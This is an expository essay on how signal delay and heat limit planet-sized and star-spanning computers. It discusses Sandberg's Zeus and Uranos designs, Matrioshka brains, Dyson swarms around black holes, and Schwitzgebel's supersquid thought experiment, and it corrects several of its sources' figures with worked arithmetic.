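A designer might try to avoid long routes by choosing which processors to connect. The binary n-cube is a network of 2ⁿ processors, each labelled with a different n-digit string of zeros and ones. A wire joins two processors if their labels differ in exactly one digit. A message can reach any processor in at most n hops, with each hop correcting one digit of the label, so a network of a billion processors needs at most about 30 hops.

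Vitanyi proved the following theorem about this network:

**If each processor has unit volume, then in every three-dimensional layout of the binary n-cube the average length of a wire is at least 7R/16n, where R = (3 × 2ⁿ / 4π)^(1/3).**

The proof has four steps.

1. A ball of radius R has just enough room for all 2ⁿ processors, so a ball of half that radius has room for only an eighth of them. From any processor, at least seven eighths of the others are therefore at a distance of R/2 or more.
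2. The average distance from that processor to the others is therefore at least 7/8 × R/2 = 7R/16.
3. A route of at most n wires leads to each of them, so the wires on these routes must have an average length of at least 7R/16n.
4. Those routes might happen to use unusually long wires. But the network looks the same from every processor and along every digit, so the same argument works for many other sets of routes. Together these sets use every wire equally often, and the bound therefore holds for the average over all wires.

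The average wire has to be at least 9 times as long as a processor is wide for n = 30, and at least 4,700 times as long for n = 60. The larger network has a billion times as many processors and needs only twice as many hops, but its average wire is about 500 times as long.

The theorem holds even if the wires have no thickness. Real wires make the problem worse because they take up space, which pushes the processors apart and makes the wires longer still. If a wire's volume grows in proportion to its length, the processors' share of the machine's volume shrinks at least as fast as 2^(−n/3). White matter in brains causes the same kind of crowding.

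The theorem doesn't apply to some networks. In a simple branching tree, for example, nearly all the wires are near the tips of the branches and can be short. But the tree still fills the same ball, so a message between distant tips has to travel just as far.

Building in three dimensions reduces signal delay by shortening the wires. *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (2024) reports that any network of N processors with few connections each fits into three dimensions with wires whose length grows as the square root of N, whereas on a flat chip it grows as N. The paper also notes growing interest in three-dimensional machines, because they could move data faster and with less energy.

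### Machines that talk to their neighbours

In *Horizons of Parallel Computation*, Bilardi and Preparata (1993) asked which computer designs could keep growing once engineers had reached the physical limits on size and signal speed. They concluded that the only such designs were networks that connect each module to its neighbours, like the squares of a grid. Each module can keep its own parts in step but can't grow beyond a fixed size. The ultimate laptop would have to work in much the same way, since a signal from one bit can reach only nearby bits in the time a bit takes to flip.

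They also found that hiding latency, which means doing other work while waiting for a signal, eventually becomes impossible. One difficulty is that a larger machine has longer waits and so needs more unrelated work to fill them.

*Scalability of Architectures and Algorithms under Fundamental Constraints* (Bilardi, 2024) presents a theorem about systems that grow larger while their technology approaches the physical limits. For most computations, the share of resources used to process information approaches zero, and the share used to transport it approaches one.

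Signal delay can nevertheless favour parallel machines, because a single processor with a large memory also has to wait for distant items. *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (Bilardi and Preparata, 1995) showed that adding processors can speed up a computation by a factor greater than the number of processors. Suppose a cube of memory is divided into eight smaller cubes, each with its own processor. Items are then, on average, half as far from the processor in their cube as they were from the original one. If travel time determines the speed and each processor needs only the items in its own cube, the eight processors together work 16 times as fast as the original one.

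## A computer the size of a planet

A signal could cross a planet-sized computer in less time than a human thought takes, but the computer's parts might go through tens of billions of steps in the meantime. Sandberg sketched such a machine, called Zeus, in the appendix to his 1999 paper. Nearly all of its volume would be wiring. It would also have to run slowly to avoid overheating, though its parts would then go through fewer steps while waiting for a signal.

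### A thin shell around a ball of wire

Zeus is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. It is about 40 per cent wider than the Earth and 1.8 times as massive. Its builders would take the carbon from the cores of giant planets or from stars. Fusion reactors outside the sphere supply power, and a shield around it keeps out radiation and carries the radiators that release its heat into space.

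A solid diamond could not be much larger. Sandberg calculates that the pressure inside would crush the crystal at a radius of about 9,760 km. A material half as dense would allow twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

The basic unit of Zeus is a node, a small block that computes, stores information or does both. A node's parts switch once per picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Sandberg wants a delay ratio of 1 inside each node, so he makes each one 0.3 mm wide, the distance light travels in a picosecond.

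Each node has about 100 links. Of these, 99 per cent lead to neighbours and take up little space, and 1 per cent lead to remote nodes. This pattern comes from research on small-world networks, in which a few long links among many short ones are enough to connect any two nodes in a few steps.

Every link joins two nodes, so there are 50 links for each node, and on average half of one link is long. A long link is 0.1 micrometres wide and, if the nodes lie on the surface of the sphere, about 12,000 km long. That gives

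wire per node: ½ × 12,000 km × (0.1 micrometres)² ≈ 60 cubic millimetres

node: (0.3 mm)³ ≈ 0.027 cubic millimetres

The long links therefore fill about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. Sandberg considers putting the nodes in a central core, in clusters throughout the interior, or in a layer on the surface with the wires running through the inside. He chooses the surface layer, which he calls a cortex, because it wastes the least space and is the easiest to cool. The nodes take up about a 2,200th of the sphere's volume, so spreading them over the surface makes a shell 1,350 m thick.

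A bigger Zeus would have a shell of the same thickness. Doubling the radius would give it eight times the volume, but each node would need twice as much wire, so it could hold only four times as many nodes. Those nodes would have four times the surface area to cover.

The shell might be much thinner. A link 0.1 micrometres wide is narrower than the wavelength of visible light, so real links would probably need more room. If they were one micrometre wide, they would take up a hundred times the space, and the shell would be only about 14 m thick.

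### Correcting the node count

The paper gives the number of nodes as 5 × 10³⁷, but its other figures give about 5 × 10²⁸. The shell has a volume of about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres, and each node takes up 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic metres. Even a solid ball of nodes with no wires would contain only about 10³². The error affects several other figures.

| Quantity | With the printed count | With the corrected count |
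|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Operations per second | about 10⁴⁹ | 5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Links | 2.5 × 10³⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁰ |
| Data per link at 4 K | one bit every 160 days | 70 bits per second |

The second row assumes one operation per node per picosecond. Sandberg notes that each node would probably contain many processors, so the true number could be up to a trillion times higher. His upper limit for the memory, 10⁴⁷ bits, looks high, because at the density he gives elsewhere for molecular memory, the shell would hold about 7 × 10⁴⁵ bits.

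The last row depends on energy. Zeus is 4 degrees above absolute zero, one degree warmer than the space around it, and can radiate only 10 GW. Sending a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, which rises with the noise in the link. If all the links share 10 GW, each could send almost no data under the printed count. The corrected count makes the design more plausible, especially as Sandberg expects Zeus to recover most of the energy it uses to send signals.

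### Two measures of the delay

A signal between two nodes of Zeus travels 12,000 km on average, which takes 40 milliseconds. In that time a node goes through 40 billion picosecond steps, so S is about 4 × 10¹⁰.

The delay is short compared with a human thought. Sandberg gives the time for light to cross one radius, 0.03 seconds, as the characteristic timescale of the whole system. Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross the full diameter, which is less than the tenth of a second a human thought takes. Zeus could therefore think at a human pace if each thought needed only one exchange across the sphere. With ten serial exchanges, a thought would take about 0.4 seconds.

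The wiring can deliver a message in about one crossing. If the long links join random places, an average of one direct link connects any two spherical regions of the shell with a radius of 11 m, because each region contains about 2 × 10¹⁴ nodes, the square root of the total. A message can hop from node to node until it reaches the right long link, cross the sphere, and hop again to its destination. The hops should add less than a microsecond.

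But a single link carries little data. Urgent messages could reach every part of Zeus quickly, but most of the information in any one part would have to stay there.

### Fast modules under slow upper levels

Sandberg models such a mind on the brain. People can react faster than their brains can act as a whole, because low-level systems handle most perception and behaviour by themselves. Slower systems, each made of many lower ones, intervene when something needs correcting. Sandberg also cites experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and says that the conscious mind takes credit for actions that lower levels carried out several hundred milliseconds before it became aware of them.

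From this he conjectures that a much larger mind, with many more such levels, could stay unified at the top. The upper levels would be slow, but this would matter little because most of the work would happen below them. They would also feel as if they were acting in real time.

The table shows one possible set of levels for Zeus, because the paper doesn't specify them. Each level is a thousand times as wide as the one below until the modules are 300 km across.

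| Level | Width | Light crosses it in | Number in Zeus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 0.3 mm | 1 picosecond | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Module | 30 cm | 1 nanosecond | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Block | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Region | 300 km | 1 millisecond | 11,000 |
| Whole | 18,000 km | 60 milliseconds | 1 |

A neuron fires in about a millisecond and the whole brain responds in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain's slowest level takes a few hundred times as long as its fastest. In Zeus, the slowest level would take 60 billion times as long as the fastest, which is far beyond anything the brain shows to be possible.

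The evidence from consciousness is also weaker than it looks, because a feeling of unity doesn't show that a mind acts on one shared, current body of information. If the top level attributes to itself whatever the lower levels do, it would feel unified even when they were working against each other. Sandberg observes that people still experience themselves as one after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, but this evidence has the same weakness.

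Decoupled DiLoCo gives the conjecture better support, because separate groups of chips training at their own pace still produced one good model. But the system had only two levels, and it had to combine what its parts had learned but didn't have to act as one from moment to moment.

Sandberg later applied the idea to whole civilisations in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* He argues that a civilisation of very fast minds could, as a whole, be as slow as it liked. The universe might move at a convenient speed for the civilisation even though it seems frozen to each member. He is replying to some futurists who expect such a civilisation to ignore the outside world because it would seem to stand still.

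### Heat and the speed of the parts

A machine that cools only by radiation has to release all its heat through its surface. The largest radius it can have is

R = 3σT⁴ / P

where P is the heat it produces per cubic metre, T is its temperature and σ is a physical constant. At 3,600 K, which Sandberg takes as the melting point of molecular matter, a ball of present-day processors could have a radius of 29 cm. A ball that produced heat as densely as a human brain could reach 2 km. For logic made of quantum dots, tiny traps for single electrons, the limit is 470 m. These figures are generous. His 1999 paper assumed a maximum of about 1,000 K, which would shrink the 470 m to less than 3 m.

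Running the computer more slowly reduces the heat it produces. An ordinary computer erases information as it works, and every erased bit releases a minimum amount of heat. A reversible computer avoids this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It still produces some heat, but *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (Earley, 2022) finds that the minimum heat per operation is proportional to the computer's speed. At a third of the speed, a reversible computer does a third as many operations per second and each produces a third as much heat, so the total heat per second falls to a ninth.

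Running the quantum-dot machine at about 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat a thousandfold and allows the machine to grow from 470 m to 470 km. In the table, a synchronised unit is a piece small enough for a signal to cross it in one cycle.

| Quantity | Change at 3 per cent of full speed |
|---|---|
| Heat per cubic metre | 1,000 times lower |
| Radius of the whole machine | 1,000 times larger |
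| Operations per second in the whole machine | 32 million times more |
| Radius of a synchronised unit | 32 times larger |
| Number of synchronised units | 32,000 times more |
| Delay ratio of the whole machine | 32 times higher |

Each unit is larger than before, but the whole has grown so much more that it is less unified. (The post has the computation inside each unit growing with its volume, or 32,000-fold. That is true per cycle. Each cycle takes 32 times as long, so per second the increase is a thousandfold.)

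The growth causes this loss of unity, not the slowing. If the builders slowed the machine to 3 per cent but made its radius only 32 times larger, about 15 km, the delay ratio would stay the same and the machine would still do a thousand times as much work per second as the original. So builders who want to keep the whole machine as closely synchronised as before have to stop enlarging it long before heat becomes the limit.

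Sandberg's scaling agrees with later theory. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) shows that the maximum rate of computation grows as R^(5/2) for a reversible computer of radius R, and as R² for an ordinary one. Making the radius a thousand times larger therefore raises the maximum about 32 million times for a reversible computer and one million times for an ordinary one. The R^(5/2) limit holds for both classical and quantum computers, until the machine is so massive that its own gravity matters.

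The second part of Earley's *Engines of Parsimony* (2020) describes a further difficulty that Sandberg's trade-off leaves out. When energy is scarce, the parts of a reversible computer drift backwards and forwards through their steps, with only a slight forward bias. If one part reaches a meeting point before the other, it will almost certainly drift away again. It can't simply wait, because waiting would erase the record of how long it had waited, and erasing information is irreversible.

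Earley compares the parts to two wagons on crossing tracks that can pass only when both are at the crossing, because each holds the barrier open for the other. If each is there a small fraction b of the time, both are there only about b² of the time. Since b is inversely proportional to the square root of the machine's radius, a thousandfold increase in radius makes independent work 32 times slower and synchronisation 1,000 times slower. Even adjacent parts slow down this much, however fast signals travel between them.

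The machine could give more energy to the parts that are synchronising, but then only a small share of its parts could synchronise at once. Earley concludes that programs for very large reversible computers should synchronise as rarely as possible. Heat is therefore a reason to use modular designs even where signal delay is not.

Coolant pipes also take up space and push the machine's parts further apart. The formula in *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* implies that a sphere of 1 km radius running at full speed has only about 0.5 per cent of its volume left for quantum-dot logic. (The post prints 0.001, apparently because of an inverted ratio.) At 3 per cent of full speed, 86 per cent is left.

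### A slower Zeus

At 4 K, Zeus can radiate 10 GW of heat, which allows it to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second, or one bit for every 200 million operations. Nearly all its operations would therefore have to be reversible, but even reversible operations would produce too much heat at picosecond speed. If the later figure for quantum dots applies to its circuits, the shell would produce almost 10²³ watts, trillions of times what Zeus can radiate.

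By the same rule as before, it would have to run about three million times slower, with a cycle of 3 microseconds instead of one picosecond. Its delay ratio would fall from 40 billion to about 14,000, and a piece of shell nearly 900 m wide could stay synchronised. The lowest three levels of the hierarchy would merge into one, so Sandberg's conjecture would only need to hold across a much smaller gap.

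A warmer Zeus would be faster but less unified. At room temperature it could radiate about 50 million times as much heat and would have to slow down only about 400-fold. Its delay ratio would then be close to 100 million.

### Would a smaller mind do better?

Sceptics of Jupiter brains argue that a computer ten billion times smaller than a planet would make a better mind. The planet-sized one would have more memory, but it would lose a lot of time waiting for signals and have more trouble getting rid of its heat.

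A ball with a ten-billionth of Zeus's volume would have a radius of 4.2 km. If its builders used the same nodes and links, the wires would be so much shorter that nodes could fill about half of it. Zeus would have ten billion times the volume but only nine million times as many nodes. An average signal would take 14 microseconds in the small machine and 40 milliseconds in Zeus.

Suppose a task consists of rounds. In each round, all the parts work separately, then combine their results in one exchange before the next round begins. The table gives the time per round for different amounts of work.

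| Work in each round, on the small machine | Total time, small machine | Total time, Zeus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 15 microseconds | 40 milliseconds |
| 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 40 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 1 second | 40 milliseconds |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50 milliseconds |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3.5 seconds |

Zeus is faster whenever the small machine would need more than about 40 milliseconds of work between exchanges. (At 4 K both would have to slow down by two to three million times to stay cool, so heat changes the comparison little.)

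Total capacity therefore matters more than delay when a task splits into large, mostly independent pieces. One example is a search through a vast number of designs that can each be tested separately. In an article carried by StatNano (2024), Sandberg suggests that a planet-sized computer could host virtual worlds for uploaded minds, and Seth Lloyd suggests quantum simulations of ecosystems. Each uploaded mind could run in a small part of the machine. In an ecosystem, most events affect only what is nearby, so most messages would be short-range. Zeus would also do better than the small machine on any task that needs more memory than the small machine has.

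The small machine is faster when each step is short and depends on the combined result of the previous one. A language model with 122 serial exchanges per token, like DeepSeek-V3, would need about five seconds per token if its parts were spread all over Zeus. On the small machine, the exchanges would take less than two milliseconds.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of task thinking is. Sceptics hold that general intelligence needs dense connections between all its parts. Defenders of large machines question whether delay would hamper jobs such as searching or sorting, and note that memory is useful in itself. Current AI supports both views. A language model needs hundreds of exchanges between its parts to write a few words, but a group of models can make progress on a research problem by exchanging only text.

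Zeus could also run fast minds in parts of its shell. A patch 11 km wide has as many nodes as the small machine, and its delays are nearly as short.

The amount of material Zeus needs is a harder problem. The same material would make ten billion of the small machines, which together would have about 1,100 times as many nodes as Zeus because they wouldn't need wires thousands of kilometres long. For a task that needs no communication between distant parts, the separate machines make far better use of the material. Zeus's wiring is worth the material only if a task is too big for one small machine and its distant parts have to exchange information often.

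Its builders could choose a design in between. If only one link in 10,000 were long, instead of one in 100, Zeus would have about a hundred times as many nodes, in a shell some 130 km thick. But each part would receive much less information from the others.

Sandberg came to favour smaller machines. In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, he calls a Jupiter-sized computer "tough" to build and asteroid-sized ones far easier. He expects any planet-sized computer that is ever found or built to be either reversible or mostly passive storage, which produces little heat.

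## A swarm around a star or a black hole

A star gives off far more power than any solid computer could use. If a planet-sized machine like Zeus ran on the Sun's whole output, it would have to glow at about 50,000 degrees to get rid of the heat. Builders who wanted that much power would need a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate machines that orbit a star and collect much of its light. It is named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described the idea in 1960. Signals need minutes to cross a swarm around the Sun and may need years to cross one around a large black hole. Such a swarm could still combine all its information into one result, but so rarely that its parts would have to run nearly everything themselves in between.

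### Uranos

Sandberg calls his version Uranos. Its machines orbit a Sun-like star independently, at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Some are solar collectors hundreds of kilometres wide, and others are microscopic devices that travel between the larger ones to repair and adjust them. Building it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kg of material, or 17 times the mass of Zeus. That is nearly all the matter in the solar system outside the Sun, apart from hydrogen and helium.

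If the machines are spread evenly over a sphere whose radius is the distance from the Sun to the Earth, two of them are on average 4/3 of a radius apart. Light takes 499 seconds to travel one radius, so the average delay between two machines is about 665 seconds, or 11 minutes, and the longest is about 17 minutes. With the same picosecond parts as Zeus, the delay ratio is 6.7 × 10¹⁴, about 17,000 times that of Zeus.

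Uranos turns 30 per cent of the star's light into usable power. Sandberg prints this as 3 × 10²⁵ watts, but 30 per cent of his figure for the Sun is 1.2 × 10²⁶. At the swarm's temperature of 395 K, that is enough to erase about 3 × 10⁴⁶ bits per second, or 10¹⁴ times as many as Zeus can. (The paper says 10²² times, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

His count of 10³⁹ nodes is also too high. At the density of diamond, the available matter would make about 2 × 10³³ nodes like those in Zeus. Even so, Uranos would have nearly 40,000 times as many nodes as Zeus, mainly because its signals cross empty space and need no wires.

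Sandberg names matter and energy as the main limits on Uranos and leaves out delay. He suggests that the swarm could do the processing while cold bodies like Zeus orbit outside it and store information.

### The Matrioshka brain

Robert Bradbury expected a single layer of machines to use only about 30 per cent of a star's energy. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), he proposed several layers, one inside another, and named the design after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost layer runs on starlight and gives off waste heat. Each layer farther out is cooler, so it can run on the waste heat from the layer inside it. Bradbury expected the layers together to use 80 to 90 per cent of the star's energy. His longer description, *Matrioshka Brains*, says that nobody has peer-reviewed it and that readers should believe it only if they can convince themselves it is accurate.

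The extra layers may add less than Bradbury thought. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, give a formula for the largest share of starlight a surface can turn into useful work. For a star at 5,800 K and a surface at 395 K, that share is 91 per cent. The formula assumes that light arrives from all directions, so it is only a rough guide for a solar collector. But it suggests that better collectors could do much of what Bradbury wanted the outer layers to do, without the longer delays.

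Bradbury's design did account for delay. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a post from the same discussion, each layer orbits as close to the star as it can without overheating, which keeps the paths between its machines short. The layers send most of their messages inward, where distances are smaller, and radiate their heat outward.

Signals sent inward still have to travel far, however. Bradbury proposed placing superconducting computers, which need temperatures below that of liquid nitrogen, beyond the orbits of the outer planets. A swarm around the Sun would cool to that temperature, 77 K, at about 26 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, not far inside Neptune's orbit. A signal from there would take three and a half hours to reach a layer at the Earth's distance. In that time, a signal could travel between the inner layer's farthest points 12 times, so the inner layer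 would have to do most of its work without the outer one.

In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, another 1999 post, Bradbury agreed that a larger brain thinks more slowly and said that growth brings diminishing returns. He expected a compact planet-sized computer to be fastest for a limited set of problems, and the nested swarm to be best for the largest ones. If a problem needed more communication than arithmetic, he would build a group of cold planetoids that used much less of the star's power. He thought this might be realistic, because the layout of the human brain suggests that communication may matter more than computation.

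In *Ultimate Limits to Computation*, Brown (1999) replied to Bradbury that delay hardly limits the useful size of a computer. Delay limits how much of the machine can work on one closely connected problem, but in his view most really hard problems don't need close synchronization. Neither Brown nor Bradbury counted the problems of each kind.

### Heat against delay

Heat forces the machines apart. Computers packed closely together need coolant, and Bradbury estimated that a planet-sized computer running on a star's full output would use more than 99.999 per cent of its power to pump coolant. Large radiators avoid this, but they take up room between the machines and so lengthen the signal delays.

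Suppose a swarm surrounds a source of power P and radiates all of it away at temperature T. Each square metre radiates σT⁴ watts, where σ is a physical constant, so the swarm's radius has to be

R = √(P / 4πσT⁴)

Signal delay is proportional to the radius R, and the energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the swarm's temperature T. Halving the temperature requires quadrupling the radius, so each joule erases twice as many bits but signals take four times as long.

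A swarm around a brighter source must also be larger to stay at the same temperature, so a hundred times as much power means ten times the delay. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, a paper that grew out of a meeting of about 25 researchers at MIT in June 2025, discusses swarms around supermassive black holes, where this matters because gas spiralling into the hole heats up and can outshine billions of stars. These black holes have a million to a billion times the mass of the Sun and sit at the centres of galaxies.

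The table applies the formula to the Sun and to a black hole of ten million solar masses that shines at 10³⁷ watts, a tenth of its usual maximum. The times show how long light takes to travel from the centre to the swarm.

| Temperature of the swarm | Delay around the Sun | Delay around the black hole | Bits erased per joule, compared with 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 K | 9 seconds | 16 days | 0.1 |
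| 1,000 K | 79 seconds | 5 months | 0.3 |
| 300 K | 15 minutes | 4.4 years | 1 |
| 100 K | 2.2 hours | 40 years | 3 |

Sandberg calculated that a swarm around the Sun could erase the most bits at a distance of 629 light-hours and a temperature of 6 K. By his formulas, such a swarm would erase about a hundred times as many bits as Uranos, but its delays would be 4,500 times as long. He rejected the design because of those delays and the amount of material it would need.

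The shortage of material would keep builders close to the star even if they didn't mind waiting. The number of erasures whose heat a square metre of radiator can remove grows with the cube of its temperature, so doubling the temperature allows eight times as many. The astronomer Jason Wright, whose work the workshop paper cites, argues that compact, hot swarms compute more per kilogram. Builders with little matter and plenty of light would therefore move inward until their machines were close to melting. A cold, distant swarm makes sense only if energy is scarcer than matter and the builders have time to wait.

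As a partial solution, the workshop paper suggests collecting energy over a wide area and beaming it to a compact core that does the fast serial work. But the core still has to lose its heat. A core the size of Zeus, with a surface at 1,000 K, could radiate about one seven-millionth of the Sun's output. Larger radiators would help, although pumping heat out to them also takes power. A swarm could therefore have a fast core, but most of its computing would have to stay spread out.

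### Choosing a black hole

The participants estimate a signal delay of about 10 minutes around a Sun-like star and of days to years around a supermassive black hole. In their main example, a swarm one parsec (3.3 light-years) in radius surrounds a black hole of ten million solar masses. A signal takes 3.3 years to travel from the centre to the swarm and 6.5 years from one side to the other. They conclude that delay may matter more than total power in determining whether such a system works as one intelligence or as a looser federation.

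Such a hole still produces its power in a small space. At 10³⁷ watts, it shines as brightly as 25 billion Suns, and that many stars are spread over tens of thousands of light-years. A mind that needed this much power would have far shorter signal delays around the hole than in a network of stars.

A dim black hole allows a smaller swarm. The one at the centre of our galaxy gives off at most a ten-millionth of its maximum possible power, so a swarm could orbit it at about 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Signals from the centre would arrive in 14 hours. The weaker radiation would also damage the machines less, and the builders would have less area to cover. But to cut the delay from years to hours, they would have to give up nearly all the power that made a black hole attractive.

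### Messages and couriers

The machines in a swarm move, so the distances between them keep changing. One proposal in the workshop paper is to keep the information still while the machines orbit through it. Each machine passes its data to the one behind it in the ring, so the data stay in the same region of space. This keeps related information together, but sending the data and correcting errors uses a lot of power.

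Bulk data could travel on couriers, machines that carry storage from one part of the swarm to another. The participants compare a courier with a radio link. If the link carries C bits per second, and the courier takes one orbital period to arrive, the two deliver equally fast when the courier holds

I = 2πC √(R³ / GM)

bits, where R is the orbit's radius, M is the mass of the hole and G is the gravitational constant. One parsec from a hole of ten million solar masses, an orbit takes about 30,000 years. With a link of several billion bits per second, the break-even load is about one zettabyte, or a trillion gigabytes.

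At the density Sandberg gives for molecular memory, a zettabyte would fit into less than two cubic centimetres, so couriers could easily carry more. However, the comparison assumes a single link. A million parallel links would raise the break-even load a millionfold, to between one and two cubic metres of memory. Couriers can provide high bandwidth, but they arrive later than a light signal however much they carry, so they suit archives but not decisions. The workshop paper therefore suggests using light for short urgent messages and couriers for everything that can wait.

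The software would also have to work with few exchanges between regions. The participants' rule is "map locally, reduce rarely", meaning that each region does as much as it can alone and the swarm combines results only when it has to. Evolutionary algorithms fit this rule because distant regions can test and select solutions separately, then share the best ones when their orbits bring them closer. The other regions can also keep working if one fails.

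The participants also suggest a mixture of experts, in which specialised programs work alone for long periods and occasionally share summaries. DeepSeek-V3 is also called a mixture of experts, but its parts are much more tightly connected. It needs 122 serial exchanges per token, so writing one token would take about 22 hours if each exchange took Uranos's average delay, and more than 500 years in the one-parsec swarm. The looser kind would still work with such delays, but the participants say it isn't ideal for anyone who wants a single coherent mind.

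### One slow mind or many fast ones

The workshop paper classifies Dyson minds by whether they are coherent or incoherent, and by whether somebody engineered them or they emerged from the interactions of simpler machines. The parts of a coherent mind are bound together as a single entity. An incoherent mind consists of many agents that share little more than a way to communicate, and might resemble an ant colony or humanity, whose members sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete. Either kind can be engineered or emergent, and a coherent mind could set up part of itself as a separate, incoherent one.

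The participants say a coherent mind may have no maximum size, as long as its architecture adapts to the growing delay. This is true in that a mind can always wait longer, but the wait becomes extreme. If a thought takes one crossing, Uranos could have a thought every 17 minutes and the one-parsec swarm could have one every 6.5 years. If a thought takes ten serial exchanges, these intervals grow to about three hours and 65 years. Even at one crossing per thought, the larger swarm would need 3,900 years to have as many thoughts as a human has in a minute.

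Whether that is too slow depends on what the mind has to deal with. Bradbury suspected that a mind needs less speed to survive in its environment than it does among its peers. The universe changes slowly, and a mind with no rivals could even suspend itself for long periods. Among rivals, as Takahashi described, a slower mind has to predict what the faster ones will do.

Some parts of the environment change too fast for even a solitary mind to respond. According to the workshop paper, radiation and particle winds near a bright black hole could wear away the machines within thousands of years. The one-parsec swarm would have only about 150 thoughts in a thousand years, and it might need to avoid a collision in less time than one thought takes. Repairs and steering would therefore have to be controlled locally.

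Like Zeus, a slow mind would be worth building for tasks with enough work between exchanges. If the one-parsec swarm captured the same share of its source's light as Uranos and worked about as efficiently, it would have 25 billion times as much power, but it would have to cover about 40 billion times the area. It would finish a round of work and exchange sooner than Uranos only if Uranos needed more than 6.5 years of work between exchanges.

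In a society of faster minds, no region has to wait for the others on questions it can settle alone. Shainline expected the same of the asteroid belt. Brown's view of hard problems and most of the algorithms the participants suggest support this choice. But the society loses the ability to act on everything its members know. If two regions each hold half of an answer, neither will find the answer until one sends its half, and they may not know which messages are worth sending.

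The workshop paper recommends a mixture of fast and slow parts, as Sandberg did for Zeus. Fast controllers would run the collectors and radiators, a few slower coordinators would manage each ring, and a global synchronizer would serve the whole swarm if the mind valued coherence. Under this plan, the swarm would be both a slow mind and a society. Whether it counts as one mind depends less on the speed of its top layer than on whether the fast layers do what the top layer decides.

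### Common aims

The participants think a coherent mind would need "extraordinary continuity of purpose" for tens of thousands of years, because its builders could assemble the swarm only bit by bit. If a civilization engineered the mind, that civilization would also have to stay stable. They propose that the slow layers would keep the finished system together by gradually shaping the goals and incentives of the fast ones.

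They don't explain why the fast layers would accept this. In the one-parsec swarm, a part could wait 6.5 years for a correction from the far side, which would be 6.5 million years of subjective time if it thought a million times faster than a human. The goals it received would have to survive all the changes it made to itself while it waited.

Human societies offer some evidence about how delay affects unity. Henson writes that fast electronic communication is turning the world's cultures into one, which suggests that long delays would keep cultures apart. Hanson objected that people maintained integrated cultures when messages took weeks. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* compares such delays with the speed of thought and notes that people in the mid-19th century still considered the Pony Express fast. Its riders took about ten days to cross the western United States.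 If minds in Uranos thought a thousand times faster than humans, they would still hear from one another after about eight days of their own time, on average. In the one-parsec swarm, even minds at human speed would wait more than four years on average.

If Hanson is right, delay alone need not split Uranos into separate cultures. But his examples are weak evidence about the larger swarm, where signals take much longer to arrive. They are also about shared culture, and people who share a culture often have opposing aims.

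The machines would share at least an interest in avoiding collisions. The workshop paper cites a calculation by the astronomer Brian Lacki that a swarm without active steering can break up in collisions within a few orbits. Even an emergent swarm would therefore probably need to coordinate its movements, which the participants mention as a reason it might be coherent. But the machines could agree about orbits and still disagree about everything else. The participants also expect that one part of an incoherent swarm might broadcast its location while the others wanted to stay hidden. In the one-parsec swarm, the machines on the far side would learn of the broadcast 6.5 years later, and their objection would take another 6.5 years to arrive.

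## A creature whose parts think at a distance

No experiment has tested whether signal delay can split one stream of experience into several. Philosophers have approached the question through imaginary creatures, and neuroscientists through patients who have had surgery to disconnect their brain hemispheres. On most theories of consciousness, distance matters only because it causes delay, and delay matters only relative to the speed of the creature's mental processes. The theories differ on whether a mind whose parts were too far apart would break up suddenly or gradually.

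### The supersquids

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) imagines the "Sirian supersquid", an animal that lives in the oceans of a planet orbiting Sirius. It has a head, a thousand tentacles and roughly human intelligence. Its head holds organs for digestion and reproduction, and most of its brain lies in nodes along the tentacles. Its nerves are reflective tubes that carry light, so the nodes stay closely synchronised, and supersquids report a single stream of experience.

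Supersquids can also detach their limbs. Transmitters on the limbs and body then replace the nerves, and the limbs can signal to one another without going through the head. A supersquid can send its limbs far across the sea with hardly any disruption to its thinking, and the whole animal still controls them as closely as when they were attached. Each supersquid uses its own wavelength, which keeps its thoughts private when its limbs mingle with those of others.

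Materialists hold that people are conscious because their matter is organized in the right way. Schwitzgebel argues that materialists should accept the supersquid as conscious too, because it talks, writes and philosophizes as people do. He calls the prejudice against beings with gaps between their parts "contiguism".

Schwitzgebel next imagines "Antarean antheads", which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects doing the work of neurons. They take about ten times as long as humans to think. The United States also consists of small parts that exchange huge amounts of information, and as a whole it monitors itself and responds to threats. Schwitzgebel sees no principled reason to deny that the United States is conscious if rabbits and antheads are. He is unsure whether this shows that the country is conscious, challenges materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or gives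 a reason to distrust general theories of mind.

Schwitzgebel treats the supersquid's signal delay as negligible, and within an ocean he is right. Light crosses 10 km of water in about 45 microseconds. In the 25 ms that a signal needs to cross between a person's temporal lobes, light would travel more than 5,000 km through water, though seawater would absorb visible light within a few hundred metres. Testing whether delay can divide the supersquid therefore requires imagining its limbs in space.

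| Distance between limbs | One-way delay | Similar delay in a human |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 km | 25 ms | Average fibre between the temporal lobes |
| 30,000 km | 100 ms | Typical timescale of mental processes |
| 90,000 km | 300 ms | Time for a sensory signal to reach consciousness |
| 384,000 km, the distance to the Moon | 1.3 s | None of these |

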